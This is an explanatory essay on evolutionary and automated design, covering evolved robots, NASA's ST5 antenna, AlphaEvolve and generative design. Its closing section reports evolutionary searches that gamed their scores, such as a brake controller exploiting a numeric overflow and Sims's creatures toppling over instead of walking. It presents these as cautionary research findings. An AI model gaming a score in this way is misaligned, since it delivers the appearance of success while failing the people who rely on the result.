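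Jakobi then returned to the triangle task under lamps that flashed at different rates. Controllers evolved on the real robot had failed completely under these lamps. For his simulator, Jakobi assumed only that a point on the triangle or the square looks brighter than a point on the black wall. Points on the floor or ceiling could have any brightness, so a controller could not rely on them. He describes the resulting behaviour on the real robot as extremely robust.

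### What a minimal simulation asks of an engineer

The demands on the engineer are clearest in a later experiment with an eight-legged robot. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi wanted the robot to walk around and avoid obstacles. Its sixteen motors make it very hard to simulate, because its legs can collide, pull against each other or leave its belly dragging on the ground. Jakobi therefore built a simulator that had to be accurate only for successful walking. It could be wrong about any other behaviour, as long as the error did not give the controller a good score.

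He calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the movements of its four legs:

v = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + h₃u₃ + h₄u₄

Here *u* is how fast a leg pushes the robot forwards or backwards, and *h* runs from 0 for a fully raised leg to 1 for a fully lowered one. Suppose two legs push forwards at a speed of 0.1 with *h* at 0.8, and the other two push backwards at the same speed with *h* at 0.2. The side then moves forwards at 0.08 − 0.02 + 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.12. This is physically wrong, since a leg in the air does not push the robot. But a controller gets the highest speed by lifting every leg that would push the robot backwards and lowering the others, which is how a real robot should walk.

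Jakobi also divided the task into four simpler ones. The robot had to turn right when it detected something on the left, turn left when it detected something on the right, back away after a collision, and otherwise walk straight ahead. He tested each separately by setting the sensor readings directly, so he did not have to simulate obstacles. He reports perfect transfer to the real robot.

The results are impressive, but the method relies on the kind of knowledge that, according to the 1990s argument, should be kept out. An engineer has to know what good walking looks like, which parts of the world walking depends on, and how wrong the model might be. Jakobi says that the choice of what to model affects which strategies can evolve. For example, a controller for the triangle task could not use the floor because he had ruled that out. He also warns that if an engineer leaves out too much, a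 good controller may not evolve.

Mouret and colleagues criticise the method because Jakobi gave no general procedure for deciding where to add noise and how much, which they say leaves engineers with a lot of experiments and fine-tuning. Jakobi had conceded in 1997 that his guidelines were not a recipe. Mouret and colleagues mention walking robots as a difficult case. The eight-legged robot shows that the method can work for walking robots, but Jakobi needed a good deal of insight into walking to apply it.

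The choice of tasks also limits what these successes prove. Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998), in *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, say that the field had mostly produced individual examples of controllers for fairly simple behaviours. Researchers had usually contrived these examples to suit a particular robot. They had chosen the problem, one of the seven decisions, to fit the other six.

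### Learning where the simulator is accurate

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed a method that depends less on an engineer's insight into the simulator. In their transferability approach, the search learns from tests on the real robot which designs the simulator can predict. For the four-legged robot, it worked like this:

1. The search evolved a population of 40 gaits in simulation.
2. Every 20 generations, the researchers ran one gait on the real robot. They chose the gait that differed most from the others.
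3. They compared the robot's real path with its simulated path. The closer the match, the higher the gait's transferability.
4. A formula estimated the transferability of all the untested gaits, giving most weight to tested gaits that behaved similarly in simulation.
5. The search continued with two goals, a long simulated distance and a high estimated transferability.
6. After 200 generations, the researchers took the gait with the longest simulated distance among those above a minimum transferability.

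Mouret and colleagues argue that using the real tests to predict distance directly is harder than using them to predict which gaits will not transfer, because a formula that predicts how far any gait will travel has to reproduce much of the robot's physics. A simple rule may be enough to predict that a gait will not transfer. For example, robots in many simulators bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so a rule could reject any gait in which the robot rises above a certain height.

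With about ten tests on the real robot, this method produced gaits that covered similar distances in simulation and in reality. These gaits went significantly further on the real robot than those from any alternative, including evolving on the real robot with 20 tests, fine-tuning a simulated gait on the robot, and predicting distance from real tests. The method did not find the best possible gait, which would have covered about 1,500 millimetres, because it avoided regions where the simulator was inaccurate, even if they contained good gaits.

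The engineer measures the simulator's faults instead of explaining them, but still has to decide how to compare two paths, which features of a gait to use to estimate transferability, and how much transferability is enough. Mouret and colleagues used the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final direction, and they call several of their choices arbitrary. The method also needs a real robot during the search, so the body has to exist already. If the search also changed the body, each real test would require building another robot.

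Scheper and de Croon (2017), in *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics*, studied another remedy using a group of small flying robots. The evolved controller receives processed sensor data instead of raw readings and gives general movement commands, which a lower-level control system carries out. An engineer has to write the layers between the evolved controller and the hardware, which are fixed before the search starts, much like the modules in the Brussels swarm experiments.

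### A robot that recovers from damage

A robot that has lost a leg also differs from its simulated model. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used evolutionary search to prepare a six-legged robot for damage that nobody had specified in advance. The usual approach is to have the robot diagnose the fault and switch to a plan an engineer has written for it. Cully and colleagues consider this impractical for complex robots because engineers cannot foresee every kind of damage.

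They evolved a large library of different gaits instead of one best gait. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) had earlier evolved a collection of walking gaits in a single run and used the transferability approach to select those that would work on a real robot.

In the later experiment, 36 numbers defined each gait by setting the size and timing of each joint's movement. The researchers sorted gaits by the share of time each of the six legs spent on the ground. Each share had five possible values (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), so there were 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The search kept the fastest gait it found for each combination. After millions of simulations, the library contained about 13,000 gaits.

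When the real robot slows down, it uses the library as a set of predictions. It tries the gait with the most promising combination of predicted speed and uncertainty, and measures how fast it walks. It then adjusts the predicted speed of that gait and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. If a gait that relies on the middle left leg fails, the predictions for other gaits that use this leg also fall. The robot stops searching when its best measured speed exceeds 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait.

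Suppose the highest predicted speed is 0.30 metres per second and the robot has found a gait that reaches 0.25. This is less than 90% of 0.30, so the robot keeps testing. If further tests lower the highest prediction to 0.27, the 90% threshold drops to 0.243, and the robot stops testing and uses the gait it has.

Cully and colleagues ran 240 tests with this set-up, 40 for each condition of the robot. They compared the results with a classic hand-designed gait.

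| Condition of the robot | Speed of the hand-designed gait (m/s) | Median speed after adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four cases with structural damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds to adapt. The paper says that robots adapt in less than two minutes, which is usually true, but the slowest 5% of these tests took more than 134 seconds. Even the undamaged robot typically needed three trials because the library came from a simulator, so the method handles the reality gap in the same way as damage.

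The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline for a damaged robot because it can't change. The table shows that adapting works much better than continuing with the same gait, but not how the method would compare with gaits that an engineer had prepared for a missing leg. The comparison on the undamaged robot is fairer, and there the evolved gaits were about 30% faster than the hand-designed one.

People chose the robot's body, the form of the gait, the simulator, the score and the six descriptors. Cully and colleagues got similar results when they used the orientation of the body instead of these descriptors, and even when they picked six at random from a list of 63. But the number of descriptors had to be small. When the robot searched the 36 numbers directly, without a library, it didn't find a gait that worked.

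The robot itself made the last two of the seven decisions, choosing the final gait and accepting it for use. It could do this because somebody had reduced acceptance to a rule about speed, which did not cover anything else an engineer might care about, such as wear on the remaining legs. Unlike with most evolved designs, an inspector could examine all 13,000 gaits in advance, although nobody could know which one a damaged robot would use.

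The method also worked on an eight-jointed robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. The researchers tried fourteen kinds of damage, such as a stuck joint or one with a permanent offset. The arm usually recovered in less than 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials.

### Designing a body in ten attempts

The robots of Cully and colleagues kept the bodies that people had designed. In *Efficient automatic design of robots*, Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023) returned to designing the body itself. They point out that evolutionary methods usually need thousands or even millions of simulated robots to produce one worth building. Some researchers have evolved bodies directly in hardware, but that takes hundreds of physical trials.

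Their method uses gradient descent rather than evolutionary search, so it does not rely on random changes. It calculates how the score would change if each part of the design changed slightly, then changes all the parts at once in the direction that improves the score. This method requires a simulator in which small changes to the design always have smooth effects that a computer can trace back from the score.

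Each robot started as a soft rectangular block, 20 by 14 centimetres, with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. The method could move or resize the holes and move the muscles, and it scored designs on forward speed. After nine rounds of changes, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, the first robot reached 0.5 body lengths per second. The researchers repeated this from 99 other random starts, and the average final speed was 0.45 body lengths per second.

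The robots consistently developed two or three legs, although nobody had specified them. Holes merged or moved to the edge of the block, leaving gaps, and the material between the gaps formed the legs. This result resembles the symmetry of the arrow robot from Brandeis, but here it appeared repeatedly.

Matthews and colleagues also tested whether everything had to be designed together. The average speed dropped to 0.31 body lengths per second when they fixed the muscles at random and changed only the shape, and to 0.08 when they fixed the shape and changed only the muscles. For this robot, the parts depended on each other as strongly as the evolutionary roboticists of the 1990s had claimed.

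The comparison with evolution is less conclusive. Matthews and colleagues allowed ten design attempts, which is fewer than the starting population of any of the evolutionary methods they cite. With so few attempts, an evolutionary search can only try random designs, and random designs barely moved. This shows that gradient descent needs far fewer attempts, but not that it finds better robots than an evolutionary search given its usual number. Matthews and colleagues also acknowledge that gradient descent, as a local method, is unlikely to find the best possible design.

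Researchers built one of the 100 optimised designs, along with an unoptimised robot for comparison. They printed moulds, filled them with silicone, let it set, and glued the two halves together. Air pressure drove the muscles. The optimised robot, tested in six runs, moved significantly further than the unoptimised one, tested in five. This confirms that the design process improved the robot, but it is a less demanding test than Lipson and Pollack's comparison of real and simulated speeds.

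The researchers also adapted the surroundings to match the simulator. They coated the robot and the floor with cornstarch to reproduce the simulated friction. Before each run, they added more and raked it into fine grooves. The seam between the robot's halves made it veer off, so two rails kept it on a straight path, although Matthews and colleagues say the rails were not strictly necessary. The cornstarch addressed the same source of error that had made the Brandeis robots slip. Adapting the surroundings is a reasonable way to test a design method, but a robot for use outside a laboratory would need a design that tolerates other floors.

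The researchers still made most of the seven decisions. They chose the task, the score, the material and the simulator, and decided that a body would consist of holes and patches of muscle. The last choice was crucial, because when they instead let the method change each particle of the simulated material separately, the robot kept its original shape and moved much more slowly. They call their choice of holes and muscles "somewhat arbitrary" and say that it may not suit metal parts or rotating motors.

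### Bodies that have stayed in simulation

The physical robot that Matthews and colleagues built only had to move forwards. Their paper also describes designs that manipulate, carry or throw objects, but these exist only in simulation. The walking robots that Huang and colleagues evolved from students' designs also exist only in simulation.

Matthews and colleagues also ran simulations in which details of the manufacturing process limited the design. Such limits keep designs buildable, as do the ready-made joints used by Lipson and Pollack and the modules used by Faíña and colleagues.

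Howard and colleagues want the search to choose the materials too. Their proposal, multi-level evolution, has one search for materials, a second that shapes materials into components such as sensors and motors, and a third that arranges components into robots. Each search keeps a library of varied solutions for the level above, similar to Cully's library of gaits. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible materials, so Howard and colleagues expect to find options that no engineer would consider. Their paper does not report a robot designed this way.

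The plan that Howard and colleagues propose contains many human choices, although they describe evolutionary algorithms as "bias-free". People would decide which properties of a material to record and which known materials to start with. They would also encode bodies with a kind of neural network that tends to produce symmetrical and repeated shapes. For materials and components, Howard and colleagues suggest using cost as the score, so that the cheapest option with given properties moves up to the next level. A more specific score might give better results, but it would make the parts harder to reuse in other robots.

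The plan would also make the reality gap harder to close. Jakobi's remedy and Mouret and colleagues' remedy were tested on robots whose bodies stayed the same. If every candidate can have a new body made of new materials, engineers can't measure one robot and use the results for the rest. Howard and colleagues hope that automated laboratories and better computer models of materials will supply the missing data, and that machines will eventually build whole robots without human help.

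## Evolved designs in engineering use

An engineering product has to meet a customer's written requirements, fit into a larger machine and pass the customer's tests, whereas a laboratory robot usually has to work only long enough to be measured. The best-documented evolved product is a radio antenna that flew on three small NASA satellites in 2006. A contractor also designed an antenna for the same satellites by hand, so the two can be compared.

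### What the antenna had to do

The satellites belonged to Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission to test new technology in orbit and measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. Each was about half a metre across, weighed 25 kilograms and had one antenna on top and one underneath. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) list the main requirements in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*.

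| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Frequencies | 8,470 MHz for transmitting, 7,209.125 MHz for receiving |
| Standing wave ratio | Below 1.2 when transmitting and below 1.5 when receiving |
| Gain | At least 0 dBic at all angles between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis, on every side |
| Size | Within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm wide |
| Mass | Under 165 g |

Gain is the strength of an antenna's signal in a given direction. The unit dBic compares it with an imaginary antenna that sends circularly polarised waves equally in all directions. At 0 dBic the two are equally strong, and every additional 3 dB roughly doubles the strength.

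The standing wave ratio *V* shows how well the antenna matches the cable that feeds it. A poor match reflects part of the signal back down the cable. The reflected share of the power is

((V − 1) / (V + 1))²

which comes to just under 1% for a ratio of 1.2 and 4% for a ratio of 1.5. Lohn and colleagues considered the task difficult because the antenna needed both a wide beam of circularly polarised waves and a wide range of frequencies.

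### How the team encoded a wire

The team worked mainly at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. One member, Derek Linden, had written his doctoral thesis on designing wire antennas with evolutionary search. Before the search began, the team decided from past experience with such antennas that this one would have four identical wire arms, each rotated 90° from the next. The search designed one arm, and a program copied it three times.

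The team ran two searches that represented an arm in different ways. In the first, an arm was a small program of drawing commands, modelled on the programming language LOGO. The command *forward* adds a straight piece of wire of a given length and thickness, and three *rotate* commands change the direction of the next piece. The commands form a tree, so an arm can branch. The second search did not allow branches and described an arm by the coordinates of its bends, which took twelve numbers for an arm with four segments.

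### The score

The first search multiplied three numbers and looked for the lowest result:

F = v × g × o

The first number, *v*, is the product of the standing wave ratios at the two frequencies, after some adjustments. A transmitting ratio above 1.15 or a receiving ratio above 1.25 is increased by twice the excess. An antenna that only just met the limits of 1.2 and 1.5 would therefore count as 1.3 and 2.0, giving a *v* of 2.6. The best possible value is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, because ratios below 1.1 count as 1.1. Lohn and colleagues thus pushed the search well inside the limits without rewarding unnecessary improvements.

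The second number, *g*, adds up how far the gain falls short of 0.5 dBic at points 5° apart. The requirement was 0 dBic, so the difference left some room for errors in the simulator. The third, *o*, adds a fixed penalty for every point where the gain is practically zero or negative.

Nobody can bend a wire exactly as a computer specifies, so the program scored each antenna several times with small random changes to the angles and thickness of the wire, and kept only the worst score. Jakobi varied his robot simulations from trial to trial for a similar reason. Varying the antennas also tended to make them work over a wider range of frequencies.

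For the second search, the team used a simpler score that considered only gain, with a target of 3 dBic.

Both searches used NEC4, an established antenna simulation program. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, too large to simulate in full for every candidate. The team therefore treated the surface under the antenna as an infinite metal plane during the search, then checked the good designs on a plane with the shape and size of the satellite's top.

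### The hand-designed antenna

NASA had hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University to supply the antennas. The laboratory's engineers used conventional methods and antenna design software to produce a quadrifilar helix, which consists of four wires wound in a spiral. The two teams worked independently.

The best antenna from the branching search, called ST5-3-10, met the gain requirement in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. Its standing wave ratios were slightly too high. Lohn and colleagues blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that correcting it would bring the ratios within the limits. They nevertheless describe the antenna as "100% compliant", although its compliance on standing wave ratio was a prediction, reasonable at the time, rather than a measured result.

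The helix did not strictly meet the gain requirement, partly by choice. The mission managers had also issued a "desired" pattern with higher gain towards the sides, rising to 4 dBic at 90° from the axis, and were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to this pattern. The contractor designed the helix accordingly, and the managers found it acceptable. The evolutionary team had ignored the desired values, so the two antennas were designed to somewhat different specifications.

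Later accounts simplify this history. When Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered the antenna for an award in 2004, they wrote that the contractor's antenna "did not meet the mission requirements" and did not mention that the managers had accepted it. The abstract in the same entry calls the evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the helix. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011), Hornby, Lohn and Linden say that both evolved antennas "outperformed" the helix.

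The strongest measurements in favour of the evolved design come from a mock-up of the satellite with an antenna at each end. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report an efficiency of 38% with two helices, 80% with one helix and one evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas. But the requirements had changed by then, and their account suggests that the helix was still the one designed for the original orbit. If so, the comparison gave the newer design an advantage.

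The evolved antenna also needed no phasing circuit, which saved parts and work. However, Lohn and colleagues admit that the branching version was somewhat difficult to make without automatic machines for bending and soldering wire.

### How much work the search saved

Lohn and colleagues estimate that their first prototype took three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. According to SpaceNews' *NASA artificial intelligence (AI) software*, the computer needed about ten hours for the initial design. People must therefore have spent most of the three person-months on other work, such as setting up the search and building the antenna.

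The estimate comes from the team that evolved the antenna, and it covers one project on each side. It also leaves out earlier work that the team could reuse. The drawing commands extended a representation that Hornby had developed with Lipson and Pollack for evolving robots, and the method of combining parents in the second search had already worked on many antenna problems. The contractor presumably also drew on years of experience with helices, so the omission is not necessarily unfair, but a newcomer to either method should expect to need longer.

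### A new orbit

NASA changed the launch vehicle while ST5-3-10 was undergoing flight qualification, the tests that hardware must pass before it can fly. The satellites would now fly in a much lower orbit, where the ground station could also appear close to the antenna's axis. The antenna now needed a gain of at least −5 dBic, about a third of the strength of the reference antenna, at all angles up to 40° from the axis.

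The evolved antenna could not meet this. Its four identical arms cancelled out each other's signal directly along the axis, and any other arm shape would have had the same fault as long as the search made four symmetrical copies. Linden and colleagues changed the set-up in several ways:

- They replaced the four arms with a single one, which removed the cancellation.
- They ruled out branches, because they had found it hard to build branching antennas precisely enough.
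- They gave every angle its own target and weight in the score.
- They replaced the penalty for weak points with one for uneven gain around the axis, since the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute.

The new gain score shows how much detail the engineers specified. Let *t* be the target at some angle, *b* a lower limit and *x* the simulated gain. The penalty is zero if *x* reaches *t*, and *t* − *x* if it lies between *b* and *t*. Below the limit it becomes

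(t − b) + 3(b − x)

and the program multiplies the result by the weight for that angle. At 70° from the axis the target was 2 dBic, the limit 0 and the weight for transmitting 4. A gain of 1 dBic there costs 1 × 4 = 4 points, and a gain of −1 costs (2 + 3) × 4 = 20. At 20° the target and limit were the same but the weight was only 0.4, so a gain of −1 costs 2 points.

In about four weeks the team had a new antenna, ST5-33-142-7, made of a single bent wire without branches. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes the changes to the search as "minimal", and Hornby and colleagues attribute the quick redesign to "adjusting our fitness function". These descriptions may fit the amount of code involved, but the search could not have found a solution until someone understood why four symmetrical arms would fail and changed the representation. The other changes drew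 on the team's workshop experience and its knowledge of how the satellites would move.

This was semi-automatic design, as Birattari and colleagues define it. An advantage of the method was that the computer could work out a completely new shape once the engineers had revised their assumptions, whereas an engineer working by hand might have had to start again.

### Tests and flight

The new antenna met the requirements in the anechoic chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and NASA approved it for all three satellites. The New Mexico laboratory that had designed the helix also made the evolved antennas for the flight. The satellites went into orbit on 22 March 2006, and the mission lasted about three months.

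Each satellite carried one evolved antenna and one helix. NASA reported afterwards that the transponders and antennas "performed flawlessly". That statement covers both kinds of antenna, so it confirms that the evolved one worked in space but not that it worked better than the helix.

ST5 also had more reason than most missions to fly an evolved antenna. As Lohn and colleagues point out, the mission existed to test new technologies, and flying an evolved antenna would serve that goal. On a mission with a different purpose, the unfamiliar design might have seemed a risk with little benefit, particularly if the mission already had an acceptable helix, as ST5 did.

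The Lunar Atmosphere and Dust Environment Explorer (LADEE) orbited the Moon in 2013 and 2014 to study its thin atmosphere. Kuroda, Allard and colleagues (2014), in *Comm for Small Sats*, report that all three of the spacecraft's antennas were evolved. Two of them received every command from Earth, so the mission would have been in serious trouble if both had failed. LADEE completed its 100 days of scientific work and an extension. The solar observatory spacecraft IRIS used a variant of the same technology, and a company called X-5 Systems was helping to commercialize the method.

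Meeting the specification does not guarantee that a design will be used. Linden and colleagues also evolved an antenna element for TDRS-C, a planned communications satellite that needed 46 of them. The original specification called for two types, one for receiving only and one for both receiving and transmitting, but the team found a single design that met the requirements for both. They started with about 150 evolutionary runs and refined the results in two further stages, scoring up to 25 million candidates in all. Most of the last 23 designs came close to the specification, and only one exceeded it. The team built that design and tested it successfully, but in 2006 the mission managers had not yet decided between it and a human design.

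### Koza's criteria

The award that the ST5 team entered in 2004 used a test devised by the American computer scientist John Koza and his colleagues. Koza had developed genetic programming, the form of evolutionary search in which the candidates are programs, and he wanted to compare its results with human work without relying on the opinion of AI researchers. Koza, Keane and colleagues (2003), in *Genetic Programming IV*, call an automatically created result "human-competitive" if it meets at least one of eight criteria:

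- A. It matches or improves on a patented invention, or would itself qualify for a patent.
- B. It is at least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new when it was published.
- C. It is at least as good as a result in an archive kept by internationally recognised experts.
- D. It is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of the fact that a machine produced it.
- E. It is at least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved better and better over time.
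- F. It is at least as good as a result that counted as an achievement in its field when people first discovered it.
- G. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- H. It holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

The ST5 team claimed criteria D, E and G. For D, they cited a workshop on genetic programming and a symposium on antennas. The workshop is weak evidence because it would probably not have accepted a paper about a hand-designed antenna. Their only reason for E and G was that the contractor had won the bid against several competitors but its antenna had failed the requirements. This supports the claim that the problem was difficult, though less strongly given that the managers had accepted a different pattern. It doesn't show that the problem was long-standing and had a series of improving solutions, as E requires.

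The criteria also don't cover how the result was produced. A search that only chose the length of one wire in an otherwise finished antenna could meet them if the result was good enough. Koza and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure.

### Koza's ratio

They call it the AI ratio, short for "artificial-to-intelligence". It compares what the automatic method delivers, *A*, with the intelligence that people supply when they apply the method to a particular problem, *I*:

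AI ratio = A / I

Koza and colleagues give Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of a low ratio. It delivered a great deal, but its developers had put an enormous amount of chess knowledge and special hardware into it. Koza and colleagues argue that genetic programming has a high ratio because a person specifies only a few things, such as the available building blocks, the fitness function and when to stop.

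Measuring the ratio requires a unit for *A* and a unit for *I*. Working time is the most practical unit for *I*, and it could also serve for *A* if we count the human work that the method replaces. The figures for the first ST5 antenna then give a ratio of 5 / 3, or about 1.7. For the redesign, *I* was at most about a month of calendar time, but there is no figure for *A* because nobody knows how long the contractor would have needed to redesign the helix.

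Even the first number depends on what we count. Suppose the team had spent 20 person-months on earlier work that this project relied on. Including all of it would reduce the ratio to 5 / 23, or about 0.2, while spreading it over ten antennas would give 5 / 5, or 1. Koza and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only the intelligence supplied for a particular problem, but this makes any method look better when its developers have already built the relevant knowledge into it. For example, the work of hand-writing a set of modules for robot swarms would not be counted when somebody used them for a new task.

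The time a designer spends is also a poor measure of the intelligence they contribute. The decision to replace the ST5 antenna's four arms with one may have taken an experienced engineer a few minutes, but the redesign would have failed without it. We can't simply divide the credit between people and search, because the project would have produced no antenna without both a suitable representation and a search through it.

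The ratio is still useful for comparing two methods on the same task if everyone agrees beforehand which work to count. But experiments that replace a search with random choice do not help to calculate it, because they measure a difference in performance rather than a share of the total intelligence, and there is no common scale for comparing an antenna, a chess computer and a robot.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

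Software suits evolved designs because a company can test a new program and install it on thousands of machines without manufacturing anything. Novikov and colleagues describe several designs that Google says it uses, produced by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's code-evolution system. The figures below are the company's own.

| Use | Result claimed by Google | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to computers in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Simulation on recent workloads, then measurements after installation |
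| Dividing up matrix multiplications for training Gemini, Google's language model | 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% | Tests on input sizes not used in the search |
| Running FlashAttention, a part of language models, on graphics processors | 32% faster for one configuration | Comparison with the original code on random inputs, then review by experts |
| Simplifying an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits | Verification tools and review by the chip's designers |

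The data-centre result is the easiest to follow. A computer may run out of memory while it still has processor capacity to spare, or the reverse, and the leftover capacity is then useless. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the computer on which to run each job. Let *c* be the share of a computer's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule gives the computer the score

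−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the computer with the highest score gets the job. If a job would take half of both, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory, the score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. The rule therefore prefers computers on which the job uses up both resources evenly.

An engineer can read this formula and predict how it will behave in a new case. Novikov and colleagues say this was one reason they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network. In this case at least, the evolved design was easier to review than the main automatic alternative.

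AlphaEvolve's simplification probably made no difference to the finished chip. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software that later turns the code into a circuit layout had independently found the same simplification. AlphaEvolve found it earlier in the process, which may help the designers.

Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% saving in Gemini's total training time implies that these multiplications took up around 5% of it. That is plausible, and even 1% is worth saving on a very expensive training run. Google also says that AlphaEvolve shortened the optimisation work from months of engineering to days of automated experiments, but this leaves out the time spent developing AlphaEvolve.

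Google's engineers checked all four cases. They have a strong reason to get this right, since a bad scheduling rule would waste the company's money, but outsiders cannot repeat measurements made inside Google's data centres. By 2026, programmers were also using AlphaEvolve to make computation on encrypted data run faster on TPUs.

### A support for a telescope

Structural parts with curved, bone-like shapes often look evolved, and some engineers call them that. Ryan McClelland, an engineer at Goddard, uses commercial generative design software to make what he calls "evolved structures". One is a titanium scaffold for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope that studies planets around other stars. The scaffold connects an aluminium cooling chamber to a carbon-fibre plate that supports the main mirror. Aluminium and carbon fibre expand by different amounts as the temperature changes, so the scaffold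 has to hold the chamber and plate together without straining either.

NASA described the process in a 2023 article, *NASA Turns to AI to Design Mission Hardware*. A designer draws the surfaces where the part attaches to its neighbours, adds the loads and marks any space that has to stay clear, such as the path of a light beam. The software then generates a shape, sometimes within an hour or two. Engineers check it for weak points with standard stress analysis before a workshop makes it. McClelland says the parts can weigh up to two-thirds less than conventional ones, but the software sometimes makes a structure too thin and a person has to check for this. EXCITE made a test flight in August 2024, which is a documented use but much shorter than years of service on an aircraft.

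Despite the name, the method is probably not evolutionary. Commercial generative design software generally relies on topology optimisation, which divides the available space into small elements, calculates how much each adds to the part's strength or stiffness, and gradually removes material that contributes little. It improves a single design through calculated changes, as Matthews and colleagues did with their soft robot, and uses no population or random mutation. The scaffold is good evidence that engineers will accept a strange shape from a computer if they can analyse it, but it is not a success for evolutionary search.

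### What the successful cases share

In all these cases, a computer could calculate how good a design was. Gain, stress and wasted processor capacity are numbers, and engineers had agreed on their importance long before anyone tried to automate the design. None of the teams had to put a number on something like comfort or ease of repair.

They also had a simulator or test they already trusted for other reasons. Antenna engineers use NEC4 for ordinary designs, and Google could replay records of real workloads. This reduces the reality gap that spoiled many robots, because people have had years to learn where such tools are wrong. Even so, the ST5 team left a margin for error and measured the finished antenna.

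Each design was a small component with a clearly defined connection to the rest of the system. The antenna had to fit inside a cylinder and match a 50-ohm cable, and the scheduling rule only had to return a number. Engineers could test each component separately and go back to an older one if it failed. This is the modular approach that advocates of evolutionary design in the 1990s hoped to abandon. The search designed the inside of each module, within boundaries that people had set.

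Finally, someone responsible for the whole system accepted the result, and none of these organisations relied on the highest score alone. NASA's managers approved the antenna after tests, and Google's chip designers reviewed the circuit.

The success rate of projects with all these advantages is hard to estimate. Companies have little reason to publish a search that found nothing useful, and even the ST5 papers give no success rate. Linden and colleagues selected the best antenna from numerous runs, and Lohn and colleagues say they did not collect statistics across runs because their goal was to produce an antenna that met the requirements.

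## Reports of designs that scored well and failed their purpose

Researchers rarely publish failed searches, but they tell each other about the ones that failed in a strange way. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018, final version 2020) collects first-hand accounts of such failures. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32.

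Two of the collection's four categories cover failures. In one, the fitness function did not measure what the experimenter wanted. In the other, the search exploited a bug in the software or hardware. The other two cover good designs that nobody had expected and parallels with living things.

### What 32 anecdotes can show

A single documented case proves that a kind of failure can happen, and a first-hand account can also explain how. But anecdotes can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many experiments they come from. Ninety cases would be 9% of a thousand experiments but only 0.09% of a hundred thousand.

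The selection of cases is also biased. Lehman and colleagues call it a "greatest hits" collection, which favours entertaining stories and failures that are easy to notice. An aircraft brake that is 10% weaker than its score suggests is less entertaining than an absurd design that nobody would build, but it could be more dangerous. Many failures also never become known outside the laboratory.

The variety of the anecdotes shows that such surprises occur in many kinds of project. Lehman and colleagues make the stronger claim that it shows how common the surprises are. They suggest surveying practitioners to measure how often researchers are surprised.

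### A brake that needed no force

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for a system that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. A good design stops the aircraft quickly without putting much stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot.

Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect designs almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Suspicious, he checked the evolutionary algorithm, found no bug, and turned to the simulator. The evolved software was creating forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero, like a mileage counter going from 99,999 to 00,000. The simulator then calculated that the aircraft had stopped without any stress.

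The missing knowledge was basic physics. An aircraft that lands at speed *v* and stops within a distance *d* has to slow down at an average rate of

a = v² / (2d)

Stopping from 60 metres per second within 100 metres requires an average deceleration of 18 metres per second squared, almost twice the acceleration of gravity. A stop with no force is therefore impossible, and a short check in the program could have rejected it, but someone would have had to anticipate that the simulator might produce such a result. Lehman and colleagues don't say how Feldt corrected the calculation, but they report that the experience led to ideas about using evolution to find software bugs.

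### Creatures that fell over

Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 failed because of a flaw in the score, not in the simulator. Sims wanted creatures that could walk or crawl, so he scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid bodies that toppled over, and some of them somersaulted to get further.

When a creature 10 metres tall falls flat, its centre of mass moves about 5 metres sideways, an average speed of 0.5 metres per second over 10 seconds. A creature 1 metre tall gets only a tenth of that. Growing taller is therefore an easier way to raise the score than walking, which requires limbs and a controller that work together.

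Sims had assumed that a creature would have to keep moving under its own power, but his score did not require it. The fault was easy to see when the creatures moved on the screen. He fixed it by letting each creature fall and settle before measuring it.

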